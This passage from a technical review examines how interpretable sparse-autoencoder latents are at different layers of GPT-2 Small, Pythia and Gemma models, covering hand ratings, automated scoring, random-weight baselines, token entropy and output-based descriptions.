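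Cunningham and colleagues also attribute the fading advantage partly to the explainer. Language models of the time sometimes missed patterns that depend on the previous or next token, and the procedure did not let GPT-4 check a description against changes in the output. For example, one latent in layer 5 is active on tokens inside parentheses, and the tokens it promotes most are all versions of a closing parenthesis. The text inside parentheses can be a date, an acronym or an ordinary phrase, so the latent is much easier to name once the promoted tokens are visible.

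The hand ratings of GPT-2 Small partly address that problem. Kissane and colleagues gave the raters a dashboard for each latent with its 20 strongest examples and a random selection of weaker ones. The dashboard also listed the tokens that the latent directly promotes, the earlier tokens that contributed most to it, and how much each attention head writes to it. The raters set a high bar, such as a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and throughout the weaker ones. They sampled only live latents, which they defined as those active at least once in 100,000 inputs. The results for each layer, with the exact 95% intervals from the paper, were:

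| Layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Nameable, out of 30 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 99% | 29 | 97% | 82–100% |
| 1 | 20 | 78% | 26 | 87% | 69–96% |
| 2 | 16 | 90% | 29 | 97% | 83–100% |
| 3 | 15 | 84% | 23 | 77% | 58–90% |
| 4 | 15 | 88% | 29 | 97% | 83–100% |
| 5 | 20 | 85% | 24 | 80% | 61–92% |
| 6 | 19 | 82% | 23 | 77% | 58–90% |
| 7 | 19 | 83% | 21 | 70% | 51–85% |
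| 8 | 20 | 76% | 18 | 60% | 41–77% |
| 9 | 21 | 83% | 23 | 77% | 58–90% |
| 10 | 16 | 85% | 24 | 80% | 61–92% |
| 11 | 8 | 89% | 19 | 63% | 44–80% |

(Loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. Setting the activation to zero scores 0%, and a perfect reconstruction scores 100%.)

With 30 latents per layer, the intervals are wide. An exact interval contains every true share under which the observed count, or a more extreme one, would not be too unlikely. For layer 8, it runs from 41% to 77%. The data don't establish a real dip at that layer. Layers 7 to 11 average 70%, and if that were the true share in all five, the chance of at least one of them having 18 or fewer nameable latents would be about 58%.

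Pooling the layers into thirds gives a clearer picture:

| Layers | Nameable | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | 107 of 120 | 89% | 82–94% |
| 4–7 | 97 of 120 | 81% | 73–87% |
| 8–11 | 84 of 120 | 70% | 61–78% |

The difference between the first and last thirds is

$$0.892 - 0.700 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.892 \times 0.108}{120} + \frac{0.700 \times 0.300}{120}} \approx 0.19 \pm 0.10,$$

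or 9 to 29 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. The two smaller steps, from 89% to 81% and from 81% to 70%, are each within what chance could plausibly produce. So the early and late layers of this set differ, but the data don't show whether the fall is steady or sudden. The boundaries matter little. Under the scheme that Kissane and colleagues use for attention heads (layers 0–3, 4–9 and 10–11), the shares are 89%, 77% and 72%.

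That calculation treats the 120 latents in each third as independent draws, but they come from only four dictionaries. A more cautious calculation treats each layer as a single observation and compares four early shares with four late ones. The gap is still 19 points, but the interval widens to about 2 to 36 points. The fall is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Differences between the dictionaries don't explain the drop in share from early to late layers. L0 is between 15 and 21 at every layer except 0 and 11, where it is unusually low. Without those two layers, the share still falls from 87% in layers 1–3 to 72% in layers 8–10. Layer 11 is also evidence against an L0 effect, since lower L0 usually goes with higher scores but this layer has the second-lowest share. The two double-sized dictionaries are in the middle third of the layers, so they can't affect the comparison between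 early and late layers.

Reconstruction quality looks like a better candidate, but the evidence for it comes mostly from layers 0 and 8. Layer 8 has both the lowest share and the lowest loss recovered. The correlation between share and loss recovered is 0.58 across the twelve layers, but 0.17 without those two. Layer 11 recovers 89% of the loss and has a share of 63%, while layer 1 recovers 78% and has a share of 87%. Loss recovered is also an imperfect guide to quality across layers, because its zero point depends on how much worse the model performs when that layer's attention output is removed.

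The raters are harder to rule out as a cause of the lower share in late layers. Kissane and colleagues expect errors in both directions, including abstract latents that the raters failed to recognise. They also don't mention hiding the layer number, so a rater who expected late layers to be difficult could have judged them more harshly. But the raters could see which tokens each latent promotes. If late latents were hard to name only because their meaning lies in the output, this should have helped most in the late layers, yet the share still fell there.

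### A flat profile in Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues plotted the median fuzzing and detection scores from their automated pipeline at each layer of Gemma 2 9B. The scores were lowest in the earliest layers and, after the first few layers, stayed constant to the end of the model.

A plot of median detection scores can look flat even when the share of high-scoring latents falls slightly. If scores follow a bell curve with the quartiles given earlier, 300 latents are enough to estimate a layer's median to within about 0.02. If the whole distribution shifts down with depth, so that the share of latents scoring above the overall median of 0.74 falls from 50% to 31%, as large a fall as in GPT-2 Small, the layer's median drops by about 0.08, which should be visible on a plot. A fall from 50% to 45% lowers the median by only 0.02. The Gemma profile is therefore hard to reconcile with a GPT-2-sized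 fall in detection scores, but a decline of a few percentage points in the share could easily go unnoticed.

Differences in L0 may even mask a slight rise in scores from the middle layers to the later ones. The dictionaries have an L0 of 32 to 35 in layers 16 to 23 and 51 to 54 in layers 31 to 39, yet their scores match. If higher L0 lowers scores here as it does elsewhere, the later layers would score slightly higher than the middle ones at the same L0. The dictionaries at layers 0, 1 and 2 have L0 values of 30, 33 and 36, among the lowest in the set, so a high L0 is unlikely to explain the low scores at the start of the model.

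Some of the descriptions suggest that the explainer's prompt may also lower scores. Paulo and colleagues picked a random sentence and displayed a few latents that were strongly active on it. One from layer 0 has the description "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects" and scores 0.70 and 0.57 on the two measures. Another layer 0 latent, for adjectives of expertise such as "skilled" and "knowledgeable", scores 0.88 and 0.83. The first description reads like an attempt to find a theme in a list of unrelated words. The most accurate description of such a latent might be the list itself, but the explainer's instructions call for a short summary of the pattern and include "Don't focus on giving examples of important tokens". If latents with arbitrary word lists are most common near the embedding, the prompt would lower early scores in particular. Two latents aren't enough to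 establish that, but rerunning the early layers with a prompt that allows lists would be an easy way to test it.

### Which differences could explain the conflict

Site alone does not explain why the profiles have different shapes. The Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 9B profiles both come from the residual stream, but they differ in the early layers. The GPT-2 Small profile comes from a different site than the Pythia-70M profile, yet both fall with depth. Site may still affect how far the share falls.

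The use of human raters also can't be the whole explanation, since scores fell in Pythia-70M too, where a language model did the judging. The judge's strictness could matter more. The GPT-2 raters wanted a pattern that held across the whole range of activations. Detection with random inactive snippets can pass an incomplete description, as in the "bank" example, where a strict rater might reject the latent for lack of a clear pattern. If such latents become more common with depth, the nameable share would fall when measured by strict human raters but stay flat when measured by automated detection.

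Paulo and colleagues compared their scores with human ratings, and fuzzing scores came closest. Unlike the verdicts on GPT-2 Small, these ratings measured how well a description fitted individual pieces of text. Raters used a four-point scale and judged 700 pieces for 81 latents. A description can fit every piece of text it is compared with and still be too broad. The agreement therefore supports using fuzzing to check whether descriptions fit, but doesn't show whether it would reproduce the GPT-2 Small verdicts.

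The choice between simulation and detection could produce both conflicting results. Simulation gives higher scores to latents that activate on one particular word, while detection gives higher scores to those that activate on scattered tokens whenever a certain subject comes up. If early layers have more single-word latents and later layers have more subject latents, simulation scores will fall with depth while detection scores hold steady or rise.

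A latent from layer 16 of Gemma 2 9B scored very differently on two such measures. Its description mentions verbs, prepositions and adverbs that indicate movement or progression. Its embedding score, which depends on whole snippets, was 0.74 because most of the active text mentions motion, but its simulation score was 0.04. In one sentence, the simulator marked "waited" as active and missed the words "to close down". Across 800 latents from four layers, the rank correlation between simulation and detection scores was 0.44.

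Fuzzing scores are hard to reconcile with this explanation. Fuzzing, like simulation, depends on identifying the right tokens, and its correlation with simulation was 0.75. If the explanation were right, fuzzing scores should be high in the early layers of Gemma 2 9B. But Paulo and colleagues plotted both measures and reported lower scores in the early layers, without making an exception for fuzzing. The measure could still be part of the explanation, because correlations across individual latents don't determine how layer averages behave, but it is unlikely to be all of it.

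The strength of the simulator may also have contributed. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 because OpenAI's public interface to GPT-4 didn't provide the token probabilities that the method needs. On one set of descriptions, the median simulation score was 0.26 with Llama 3.1 8B, 0.29 with the 70B version and 0.33 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A weak simulator would change the pattern across layers only if it lowered scores more for late latents than for early ones. That is plausible if late latents are more complex, but these medians aren't broken down by layer.

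Poor dictionaries are a plausible cause in Pythia-70M. Replacing the residual stream at layer 2 with its reconstruction raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, from 25 to 40, which is a large loss of information for a single layer. When Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on the MLPs, many latents never became active, except in the early layers. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as neurons, sometimes fewer than half were active enough to score. Dead latents alone would therefore make the nameable share, if computed over all latents, fall with depth in the MLPs. The researchers kept more latents alive by using separate encoder and decoder matrices instead of a shared one.

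In Pythia-70M, average scores were similar for dictionaries of very different sizes. In GPT-2 Small, the late layers had low shares even though their dictionaries reconstructed activations about as well as those of many earlier layers. Better dictionaries might make the shares in Pythia-70M more even across layers, but poor dictionary quality is a less convincing explanation for the low shares in GPT-2 Small.

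Two layers are a larger fraction of a small model than of a large one. If latents in the last two layers of every transformer were hard to name because those layers prepare the output, the affected layers would make up a third of the Pythia-70M profile, a sixth of GPT-2 Small's and a twentieth of Gemma 2 9B's. Four early layers of Gemma 2 9B cover roughly the same fraction of the model as layer 0 of GPT-2 Small, so a dip confined to those four might not appear in a smaller model. These differences in depth could account for much of the contrast with Pythia-70M. They explain GPT-2 Small less well, because its share of nameable latents had already fallen to 68% in layers 8 and 9, and was 72% in the last two.

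Kissane and colleagues also rated one layer of a larger model, layer 6 of Gemma-2B, and found 66% of 30 latents nameable (interval 47% to 83%). That dictionary had an L0 of 90 and was trained with a different loss function and on different text, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

The measure and the model are the strongest remaining explanations, and the three studies can't separate them because both falling profiles come from small models and neither uses detection. Simulation scores at every layer of Gemma 2 9B would distinguish the two. At the prices Paulo and colleagues list, using Llama 3.1 70B to score 300 latents from each of the 42 layers, or 12,600 in total, would cost about $450 for simulation and $75 for detection. If simulation scores fell with depth while detection scores stayed flat on the same latents, the measure would be responsible. If both stayed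 flat, the cause would have to be the small models or their dictionaries.

### What newer dictionaries add

Several large comparisons from 2025 and 2026 report interpretability scores for newer kinds of SAE, but they don't show how scores change with depth. The main set of SAEs that Karvonen and colleagues trained uses one middle layer per model, layer 12 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 8 in Pythia-160M. That is a sensible way to compare SAE designs. Comparing scores between the two models wouldn't isolate the effect of depth, because the models differ as well as the layers.

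Their benchmark does include a related measure, feature absorption, that works at any layer. Absorption occurs when a latent for a general concept fails to activate on some cases because more specific latents activate instead. A latent for words beginning with S might be active on 95% of such words and inactive on the rest for no apparent reason. Raters who see only active examples can't notice these gaps, and detection with random inactive snippets would seldom include the missing words. A layer with a lot of absorption could therefore have a high nameable share even though many of the names are slightly wrong.

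*ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single dictionary on several layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each token, the SAE learns from the activation at whichever layer between 3 and 11 matters most to the model's prediction. GPT-4o rated 100 latents per method from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.44 for this dictionary and 4.15 for a TopK SAE trained only on layer 11. The difference doesn't show that latents from layers below 11 are easier to name, since the two dictionaries also differ in how their training activations were chosen.

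The same paper counts 5,319 "interpretable" latents in the new dictionary and 2,916 in the TopK one, which would be 32% and 18% of 16,384 latents. But a latent qualifies if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold in at least four contexts, whether or not anyone can name it. The figures are therefore closer to counts of live latents than to nameable shares. The new dictionary could still yield a new kind of depth profile. In the sample of 100 latents, 87% drew all their selected activations from a single layer, so a researcher could group latents by layer and compare scores within one dictionary. This would avoid differences in dictionary size and training between layers, although each layer's latents would represent only the tokens for which the method chose that layer.

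*Beyond Token Scale* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful recent result for judging a depth profile, although it studies only one layer. The team trained five kinds of SAE on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, all with 65,536 latents and the same training text. A standard BatchTopK SAE reconstructs the activation at each token, while a Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs the average activation over a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. The team sampled 1,000 latents at random from each dictionary, without filtering out dead ones. A latent passed if at least six of ten strongly activating contexts, all from different documents, shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. The share that passed was 17.2% for BatchTopK and 34.8% for Mean-Chunk.

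Changing the training objective at one layer therefore moved the share by almost 18 points, nearly as much as the 19-point difference between the first and last thirds of GPT-2 Small. A depth profile is meaningful only if every layer's dictionary is trained with the same objective, and even then the profile depends on that objective. An SAE that averages over passages might yield more nameable latents where the model carries information about a subject across many tokens, but lose those that respond to single words.

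The pass rule matters just as much, because it excludes any latent that a surface pattern can explain. The GPT-2 raters would count a latent for one particular word as nameable, but it would fail here. If early layers contain mostly such latents, this rule would give them a low share, and the measured share could rise with depth in the same dictionaries where the hand-rated share falls. Claims that middle layers are the most interpretable sometimes depend on a definition like this one, which requires a latent to be abstract as well as nameable.

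The falling profiles are mainly of historical interest for work on current models, because they come from models with about 100 million parameters or fewer. The older of the two also used dictionaries of 1,024 latents and GPT-3.5 as its judge. The Gemma 2 9B profile is a better starting point, at least for the residual stream and for scores based on activating text. It gives little reason to expect a large drop towards the output, and suggests that a difference is most likely in the first few layers.

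Measuring a new profile mostly requires a large enough sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the share from 89% to 70%, a researcher needs about 65 latents at each of two depths. If the shares are near 50%, detecting a ten-point difference requires about 390 latents per depth, and a five-point difference about 1,570. The Gemma Scope 2 release makes such a study practical on Gemma 3 models. However, the four layers it covers most heavily start a quarter of the way up the model, well above the layers where Gemma 2 9B scored lowest, so a profile built on those four alone could miss the early dip and look flat.

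## Sorting named latents into token-level, abstract and output-related kinds

The nameable share gives equal weight to a latent for the word fragment "lat" and a latent for counterfactual statements, so two layers can have the same share even if the names in one are much more informative. Under the three-part picture introduced earlier, the mix should shift with depth from token-level latents to abstract ones, and then to latents that help produce the next token.

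The proposed mechanism starts with the tokenizer, which splits many words into pieces. The surname "Dovlatov" and the web address "latimes.com" both contain the token "lat", which has no meaning of its own in either. A model has to join such pieces before it can use the word, and it would naturally do this in the early layers. Middle layers can then combine words into concepts, and the last layers have to turn the result into scores for the next token. Zeng and colleagues cite *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad et al., 2024) for the finding that early layers mainly do this joining, called detokenization, while deeper layers contribute more directly to the prediction.

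If this account is right, latents for single tokens should become rarer over the first few layers, and latents that depend on context should become more common. Near the end of the network, the tokens a latent promotes should identify it better than the text that activates it. These changes should not appear in a network with random weights, because it has not learned to combine tokens or make predictions.

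### A sorting procedure

It is safer to sort latents by what they do than by their written descriptions, because explainers often give simple latents abstract-sounding names. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a latent that is active on the token "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The explainer described it as nouns for individuals or entities with authority over something, so sorting by description would class it as abstract.

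**Token entropy.** Heap and colleagues measure how widely a latent's activity spreads over the vocabulary. They take the examples that activate the latent most strongly and add up its activation on each distinct token $v$, which gives a total $a_v$. The entropy of these totals is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v, \qquad p_v = \frac{a_v}{\sum_u a_u}$$

(The choice of base 2 only sets the unit, which is bits.) Suppose a latent for imposing rules has totals of 20 on "impose", 10 on "imposed", 5 on "imposes" and 5 on "enforce". The proportions are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125, so

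$$H = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.125 \times 3 + 0.125 \times 3 = 1.75 \text{ bits}$$

An entropy of 1.75 corresponds to a latent that spreads its activity evenly over about 3.4 tokens ($2^{1.75}$). A latent active on only one token has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on 64 tokens has an entropy of 6.

Tokenizers treat "act", "Act" and "acting" as different tokens, so a latent for one family of words can have the same entropy as a latent for several unrelated words. Merging word forms before calculating entropy mostly fixes this. A latent with high entropy also isn't necessarily abstract, because a latent with no pattern activates on many different tokens too. Entropy is therefore only useful for sorting latents that have already passed a nameability test.

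A latent can have an entropy near zero and still depend on context, like the one for "bank" in text about rivers. Heap and colleagues list three examples for a latent in layer 8 of Pythia-6.9B, and in each one it is active on "Development" directly after "Economic". The explainer described it as nouns and phrases about economic concepts and business. To test whether the latent depends on context, a researcher can collect random occurrences of "Development" and count how many activate it. The latent is token-level if nearly all of them do, and it responds to a two-word sequence, or bigram, if only those after "Economic" do.

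Changing one word at a time can test a more specific hypothesis. Kissane and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small sentences in which John and Mary go somewhere and John then hands an item to someone, so the right next word is "Mary". Three latents in layer 5 affected the answer, and all three seemed to be active on a repeated name that had earlier stood next to "and". The team ran the model on altered sentences and copied the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name into the original run. When the altered sentences had new names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name's place relative to "and", the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When the only change was replacing "and" with "alongside", it kept only 43%. The test supports naming the latents based on "and", although it changed whole attention outputs and not the three latents alone.

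Multiplying a latent's decoder direction by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it directly promotes. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to words with several meanings. In a sentence about astronauts, the most active latent on "space" promoted "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity". In a sentence about a gap between teeth, a different latent was most active on "space" and promoted "Layout", "occupied" and "vacated". These lists help to name the two latents, but few of the words would plausibly come next in those sentences. A latent should count as output-related only if its promoted tokens are likely continuations and explain it better than the activating text does.

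| Token entropy | Active on most occurrences of its tokens? | Better explained by likely next tokens? | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Yes | No | Token-level | "Stark" in any word or name |
| Low | No | No | Token in context | "bank" in text about rivers |
| High | No | No | Abstract | A repeated name that once followed "and" |
| Any | Either | Yes | Output-related | A closing parenthesis is due |

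The kinds overlap. For example, the latent described earlier as "16 came before, add 1" depends on context and also promotes "17". Giving each latent one label for its input and another for its output is cleaner than forcing it into a single kind. The next section covers how to score the output label.

### The top latents of 144 attention heads

The main evidence for the three-part picture in SAE latents comes from the GPT-2 Small attention dictionaries, the same ones whose hand-rated share falls with depth. Each of these SAEs takes in the joined outputs of 12 heads, so a latent's decoder direction $d_i$ divides into 12 slices, one per head. Kissane and colleagues use the lengths of the slices to estimate how much of latent $i$ comes from head $k$:

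$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert_2}{\sum_{j=1}^{12} \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert_2}$$

If all 12 heads contribute equally, each scores about 0.08. If only one contributes, it scores 1. For each of the model's 144 heads, one of the authors inspected the ten latents with the highest scores:

| Layers | What most of the latents respond to | What else appears |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Single tokens, bigrams and other syntax | Specific verbs, fragments of names, some tracking of nearby and distant context |
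| 4–9 | Families of related verbs, assertions, descriptions of people and things | In the later layers of this band, compound phrases and concepts such as justification, time and distance |
| 10–11 | Some complex concepts, such as counterfactuals and tense | In the last layer, mainly grammatical adjustments and some bigram completions |

Abstraction therefore rises through the middle layers and tapers off at the end, as the picture predicts. But the summary gives no counts, so the share of abstract latents in each layer can't be calculated. It also covers only ten latents per head, at most 1,440 of the roughly 344,000 in the 12 dictionaries (0.4%), and the scoring used to select them favours latents that come mostly from one head. If abstract latents tend to need several heads, few would be selected. Sorting the 360 randomly chosen latents from the hand ratings would give a better estimate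 of each layer's mix.

Even in this inspection, there were exceptions in both directions. Some latents in layers 0–3 track long stretches of context, and complex concepts persist into layers 10 and 11. Latents that help predict the next token also appear well before the final layers. For example, head 1 of layer 5 specialises in induction, which means continuing a sequence that has appeared before, such as predicting C after "A B C … A B". The head's top latents were active where at least two earlier tokens matched. Kissane and colleagues confirmed the behaviour without the SAE by replacing one of the matching tokens in real text with a random one. The head's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05. The natural name for such a latent includes the predicted token, even though the latent is less than halfway up the model.

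A head's position is also not enough to tell what kind of latent it writes. Only 14 of the 144 heads had ten closely related top latents. Head 2 of layer 10 had latents for copying a digit from earlier in the text and for continuing web addresses after "pic.twitter.com/". Removing this head harmed performance on both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer.

### What SAEs find in a random network

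A count of kinds needs a baseline, because some latents may be easy to name whatever the model has learned. The study by Heap and colleagues, which first circulated as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, provides one. The team trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using five versions of each:

| Version | Weights in the layers | Token embeddings |
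|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Trained |
| Randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the trained weights | Random, but fixed for each token |
| Step 0 | Pythia's own weights before training | As they were before training |
| Control | Trained | New random noise at every occurrence of a token |

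In the control, the word "papers" enters the network as a different vector every time, so nothing in the activations reliably identifies it, and scores should be close to chance.

The team used TopK SAEs with 32 active latents per token and 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions. They sampled 100 latents from each SAE and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score them. The main measure was fuzzing, reported as the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

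Latents from random networks scored about as well as latents from trained ones, and both scored far above the control. Detection gave a similar result in the smaller models and in Pythia-6.9B. The general pattern also held with longer SAE training in the 70M and 410M models and across a range of dictionary sizes in the 160M model. It is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of one SAE configuration, although all the models belong to one family.

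#### Scores by layer

Fuzzing and detection scores both declined with depth in the 70M, 160M and 410M models, but neither declined in the 1B model. This helps explain why the earlier depth profiles fell in Pythia-70M but not in Gemma 2 9B. Those profiles used different measures, but the choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because fuzzing and detection scores also decline in small Pythia models. The size of the model or the quality of its dictionaries probably matters more.

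Heap and colleagues describe an overall decline in the small models and don't limit it to the trained version. If random networks show it too, the growing complexity of learned concepts can't fully explain it. Something about stacking layers, or about training SAEs on deeper activations, would also have to lower the scores.

Pythia-6.9B complicates any simple rule about size, because the trained version's fuzzing scores seemed to drop in the later layers. Short SAE training is a possible cause. Each SAE in the main experiment was trained on 100 million tokens, and the largest dictionaries had about 262,000 latents. In a separate test on the 1B model, SAEs trained on only 1 million tokens scored slightly lower than usual in the earliest layers, and their scores fell sharply with depth. Though extreme, this test shows that undertraining SAEs can make scores fall with depth in a model where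 they otherwise don't.

#### Why random networks have nameable latents

A random network still receives real text. Except in the control, each token enters as the same vector every time, and the residual stream carries that vector upwards while the layers add to it. An SAE can therefore learn a latent for a common token at almost any depth. Heap and colleagues offer a more general argument based on superposition, the idea that activations represent more concepts than they have dimensions because only a few concepts are active at once. If $z$ is a long, mostly zero list of concepts and $D$ squeezes it into a shorter vector $x$, then multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

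$$x = Dz + \varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise. The output is still a sparse mixture of the same concepts, only along different directions. Random layers may also add sparse structure of their own. In toy experiments, SAEs could represent the outputs of a random MLP almost as sparsely when its inputs were plain Gaussian noise as when they were superposed. The paper leaves open which effect dominates in full transformers.

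The sampled latents fit the simpler explanation. Random versions of Pythia-6.9B had latents for "papers" at layer 4, "small" at layer 12 and "tasks" at layer 24. A latent at layer 28 was active on "lat" in "latimes", "superlativeness" and "Dovlatov". A trained model should have joined these fragments into separate words long before that layer, but a random one has not learned which fragments belong together.

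Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in 2023, when they trained an SAE on a one-layer model with random weights. The SAE had many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the team could not find sensible names for them.

#### Entropy separates what the scores do not

Token entropy did distinguish trained networks from random ones. It rose with depth in trained models, so deeper latents were less likely to concentrate on a single token. In random networks, entropy was generally lower and did not rise with depth. The control had high entropy at every depth because its latents had no consistent tokens to respond to.

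This is good evidence for the first part of the three-part picture, that latents move away from single tokens as a trained model processes text. The random networks show that depth alone doesn't cause the change. The result is weaker evidence about the last layers, because entropy stays high if a latent is active on many different words that all precede the same next token. Abstract and output-related latents can therefore look identical on this measure, and a rise in entropy that continues to the final layer is compatible with the tapering of abstraction in GPT-2 Small.

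A plot of entropy against fuzzing score for individual latents of Pythia-6.9B shows what training adds. In random networks, latents that were active on a wider variety of tokens (higher entropy) generally had worse scores. This relationship was weaker in the trained network because some latents had both high entropy and high scores, meaning that a single description predicted their activity even though it was spread over many tokens. A count of learned abstractions should include these latents.

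#### Replies to the random-network result

Critics of the result argue that single-token latents are enough to explain why trained and random networks get matching scores. "Active on this token" is the easiest description for a language model to write and check, so a dictionary full of such latents will score well even if the network has learned nothing. They also note that dictionaries from trained models contain latents that random networks should lack, such as latents for a token's position in the text. On this view, the experiment reveals a weakness in average scores and isn't evidence against SAEs.

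Heap and colleagues largely agree. They claim only that high average scores are insufficient evidence that SAEs capture what trained models learn, not that SAEs fail to do so. The entropy results support both sides on this point. But the reply doesn't answer the criticism of the nameable share, which, like the average scores, is an aggregate and gives full credit to a latent for "papers".

A name like "active on the token 'papers'" may be accurate, but it shows only that the token's identity is still available at that layer, which is predictable from the input. To understand the computation, we would need to know what the model does with that information, such as whether a later layer uses it to identify a topic. We could therefore name 80% of a layer's latents after single tokens and still understand almost none of its computation.

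Comparing the model with a copy that has random weights makes the problem measurable. Suppose 70 of 100 sampled latents pass the naming test in a trained layer, and 68 of 100 pass in the same layer of the random copy. If 30 of the 70 have high entropy, compared with 3 of the 68, the trained layer has 27 more nameable latents that don't depend on a single token. Discarding every low-entropy latent would remove too much, because a latent that fires on "Development" only after "Economic" may reflect something the model learned. The context test can recover such latents.

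### Newer evidence on concepts and word senses

Two studies from 2025 and 2026 look at kinds of latent by depth in other ways, and they give different impressions of how early abstraction begins. The multi-layer dictionary of Zeng and colleagues, which covers layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, allows a comparison within a single set of latents. GPT-4o sorted 100 of them into four types, and the team recorded which layers supplied the tokens with the strongest activations:

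| Type of latent | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55% | 10% | 35% |
| A concept that different words express | 75% | 2% | 24% |
| A role in context, such as comparison or cause | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Punctuation, numbers, function words, fragments or noise | 26% | 34% | 40% |

Concepts and contextual roles come mostly from the shallowest layers available, while punctuation and fragments tend to come from the deepest, which is almost the reverse of what the three-part picture predicts. Individual latents vary just as much. All 64 recorded tokens for a comparison latent, active on words such as "than" and "compared", came from layer 3, while all 64 for a latent for the word "free", as in "free market", came from layer 11.

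Zeng and colleagues don't treat the table as evidence against the usual view. Their method selects the layer where a token's vector most affects the prediction, which may not be the layer where a given kind of latent is most common. A concept can also persist in the residual stream for many layers after the model forms it.

The sample is also small. GPT-4o classified only about 6% of latents as contextual, and most latents draw all their tokens from a single layer, so the 76% for that type probably reflects four or five latents. The method also leaves out layers 0–2 and everything after layer 11, where, on this picture, token-level and output-related latents should be most common. And because the four types describe only the activating text, an output-related latent would be assigned to whichever type its input resembled.

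The table shows that abstract latents exist by layer 3 of this 16-layer model. This is consistent with detokenization in the first few layers, but it contradicts a rule that every latent in the first third of a model is token-level.

Minegishi and colleagues test something narrower, namely whether an SAE separates the meanings of one word. Their benchmark has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a target word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For each pair, the team checks whether the same latent is the most active one on the target word in both contexts. Specificity is the proportion of different-meaning pairs in which the strongest latent changes:

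$$\text{specificity} = \frac{\text{different meaning, different latent}}{\text{all pairs with different meanings}}$$

In GPT-2 Small, specificity improved from about the sixth layer on (layer 5 in the numbering used elsewhere, since the paper counts from one). This layer is within the range of layers where the inspection of attention heads found increasingly complex concepts. A latent that distinguishes outer space from a gap between teeth can't depend on the token alone, so the result fits a shift from token-level to contextual latents.

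Specificity also rises when the strongest latent is unstable. If that latent changed in every pair, including the 556 in which the meaning stayed the same, specificity would be 100% but accuracy over all pairs would be only 50%. Minegishi and colleagues confirmed that an SAE with random activations reaches this upper limit, and they recommend accuracy or F1 as safer measures because both also depend on the same-meaning pairs. Their SAEs had more active latents and larger reconstruction errors in the deeper layers, either of which could make the strongest latent less stable. Accuracy at each layer would show whether the deeper dictionaries separate meanings better or whether their strongest latent just changes more often.

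## Scoring latents by their effect on the model's output

Latent 157 in a layer 32 dictionary of Gemma 2 9B has no simple description based on the text that activates it. Its detection score is 0.6, lower than the scores of at least three quarters of the scored latents in dictionaries of that size. But when Paulo and colleagues amplified it, the model produced words associated with reputation. The latent is active where such words are likely to come next. This could happen in a restaurant review, a libel case or a politician's apology, and an explainer would have to predict the next word in each snippet to find what the snippets have in common.

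An explainer has to approximate what the model computed up to layer 32 to describe this latent by its inputs, but only has to notice a theme in a list of words to describe it by its outputs. Paulo and colleagues suggest that describing latents by their inputs may become very hard in highly capable models, while describing them by their outputs may stay easy for some latents.

The closing-parenthesis latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M shows how such a latent can arise. Cunningham and colleagues took 20 contexts where its activation was at least half its maximum, removed the previous layer's latents one at a time, and ranked them by how much each removal reduced that activation. They suggest that earlier layers detect the various situations that come before a closing parenthesis, and that the last layer turns these into one prediction.

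Sometimes the most precise name for a latent describes both its input and its effect on the output. Another latent is active mostly on apostrophes, but not all of them, since other latents cover cases like "I'll" and "don't". Removing it mainly lowers the score of the token "s". The name "an apostrophe that 's' will follow" is therefore more precise than one based on the input or the output alone.

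### Projecting the write direction onto the vocabulary

The cheapest way to find an output-side name uses only the model's weights. As in the previous section, it multiplies the latent's decoder direction $d_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, here after applying the model's final normalisation:

$$w_i = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(d_i)$$

Each token in the vocabulary gets a score, high if the latent promotes it and low if the latent suppresses it. A person or a language model then looks for a theme among the tokens. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) give GPT-4o mini the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and ask it to describe the latent.

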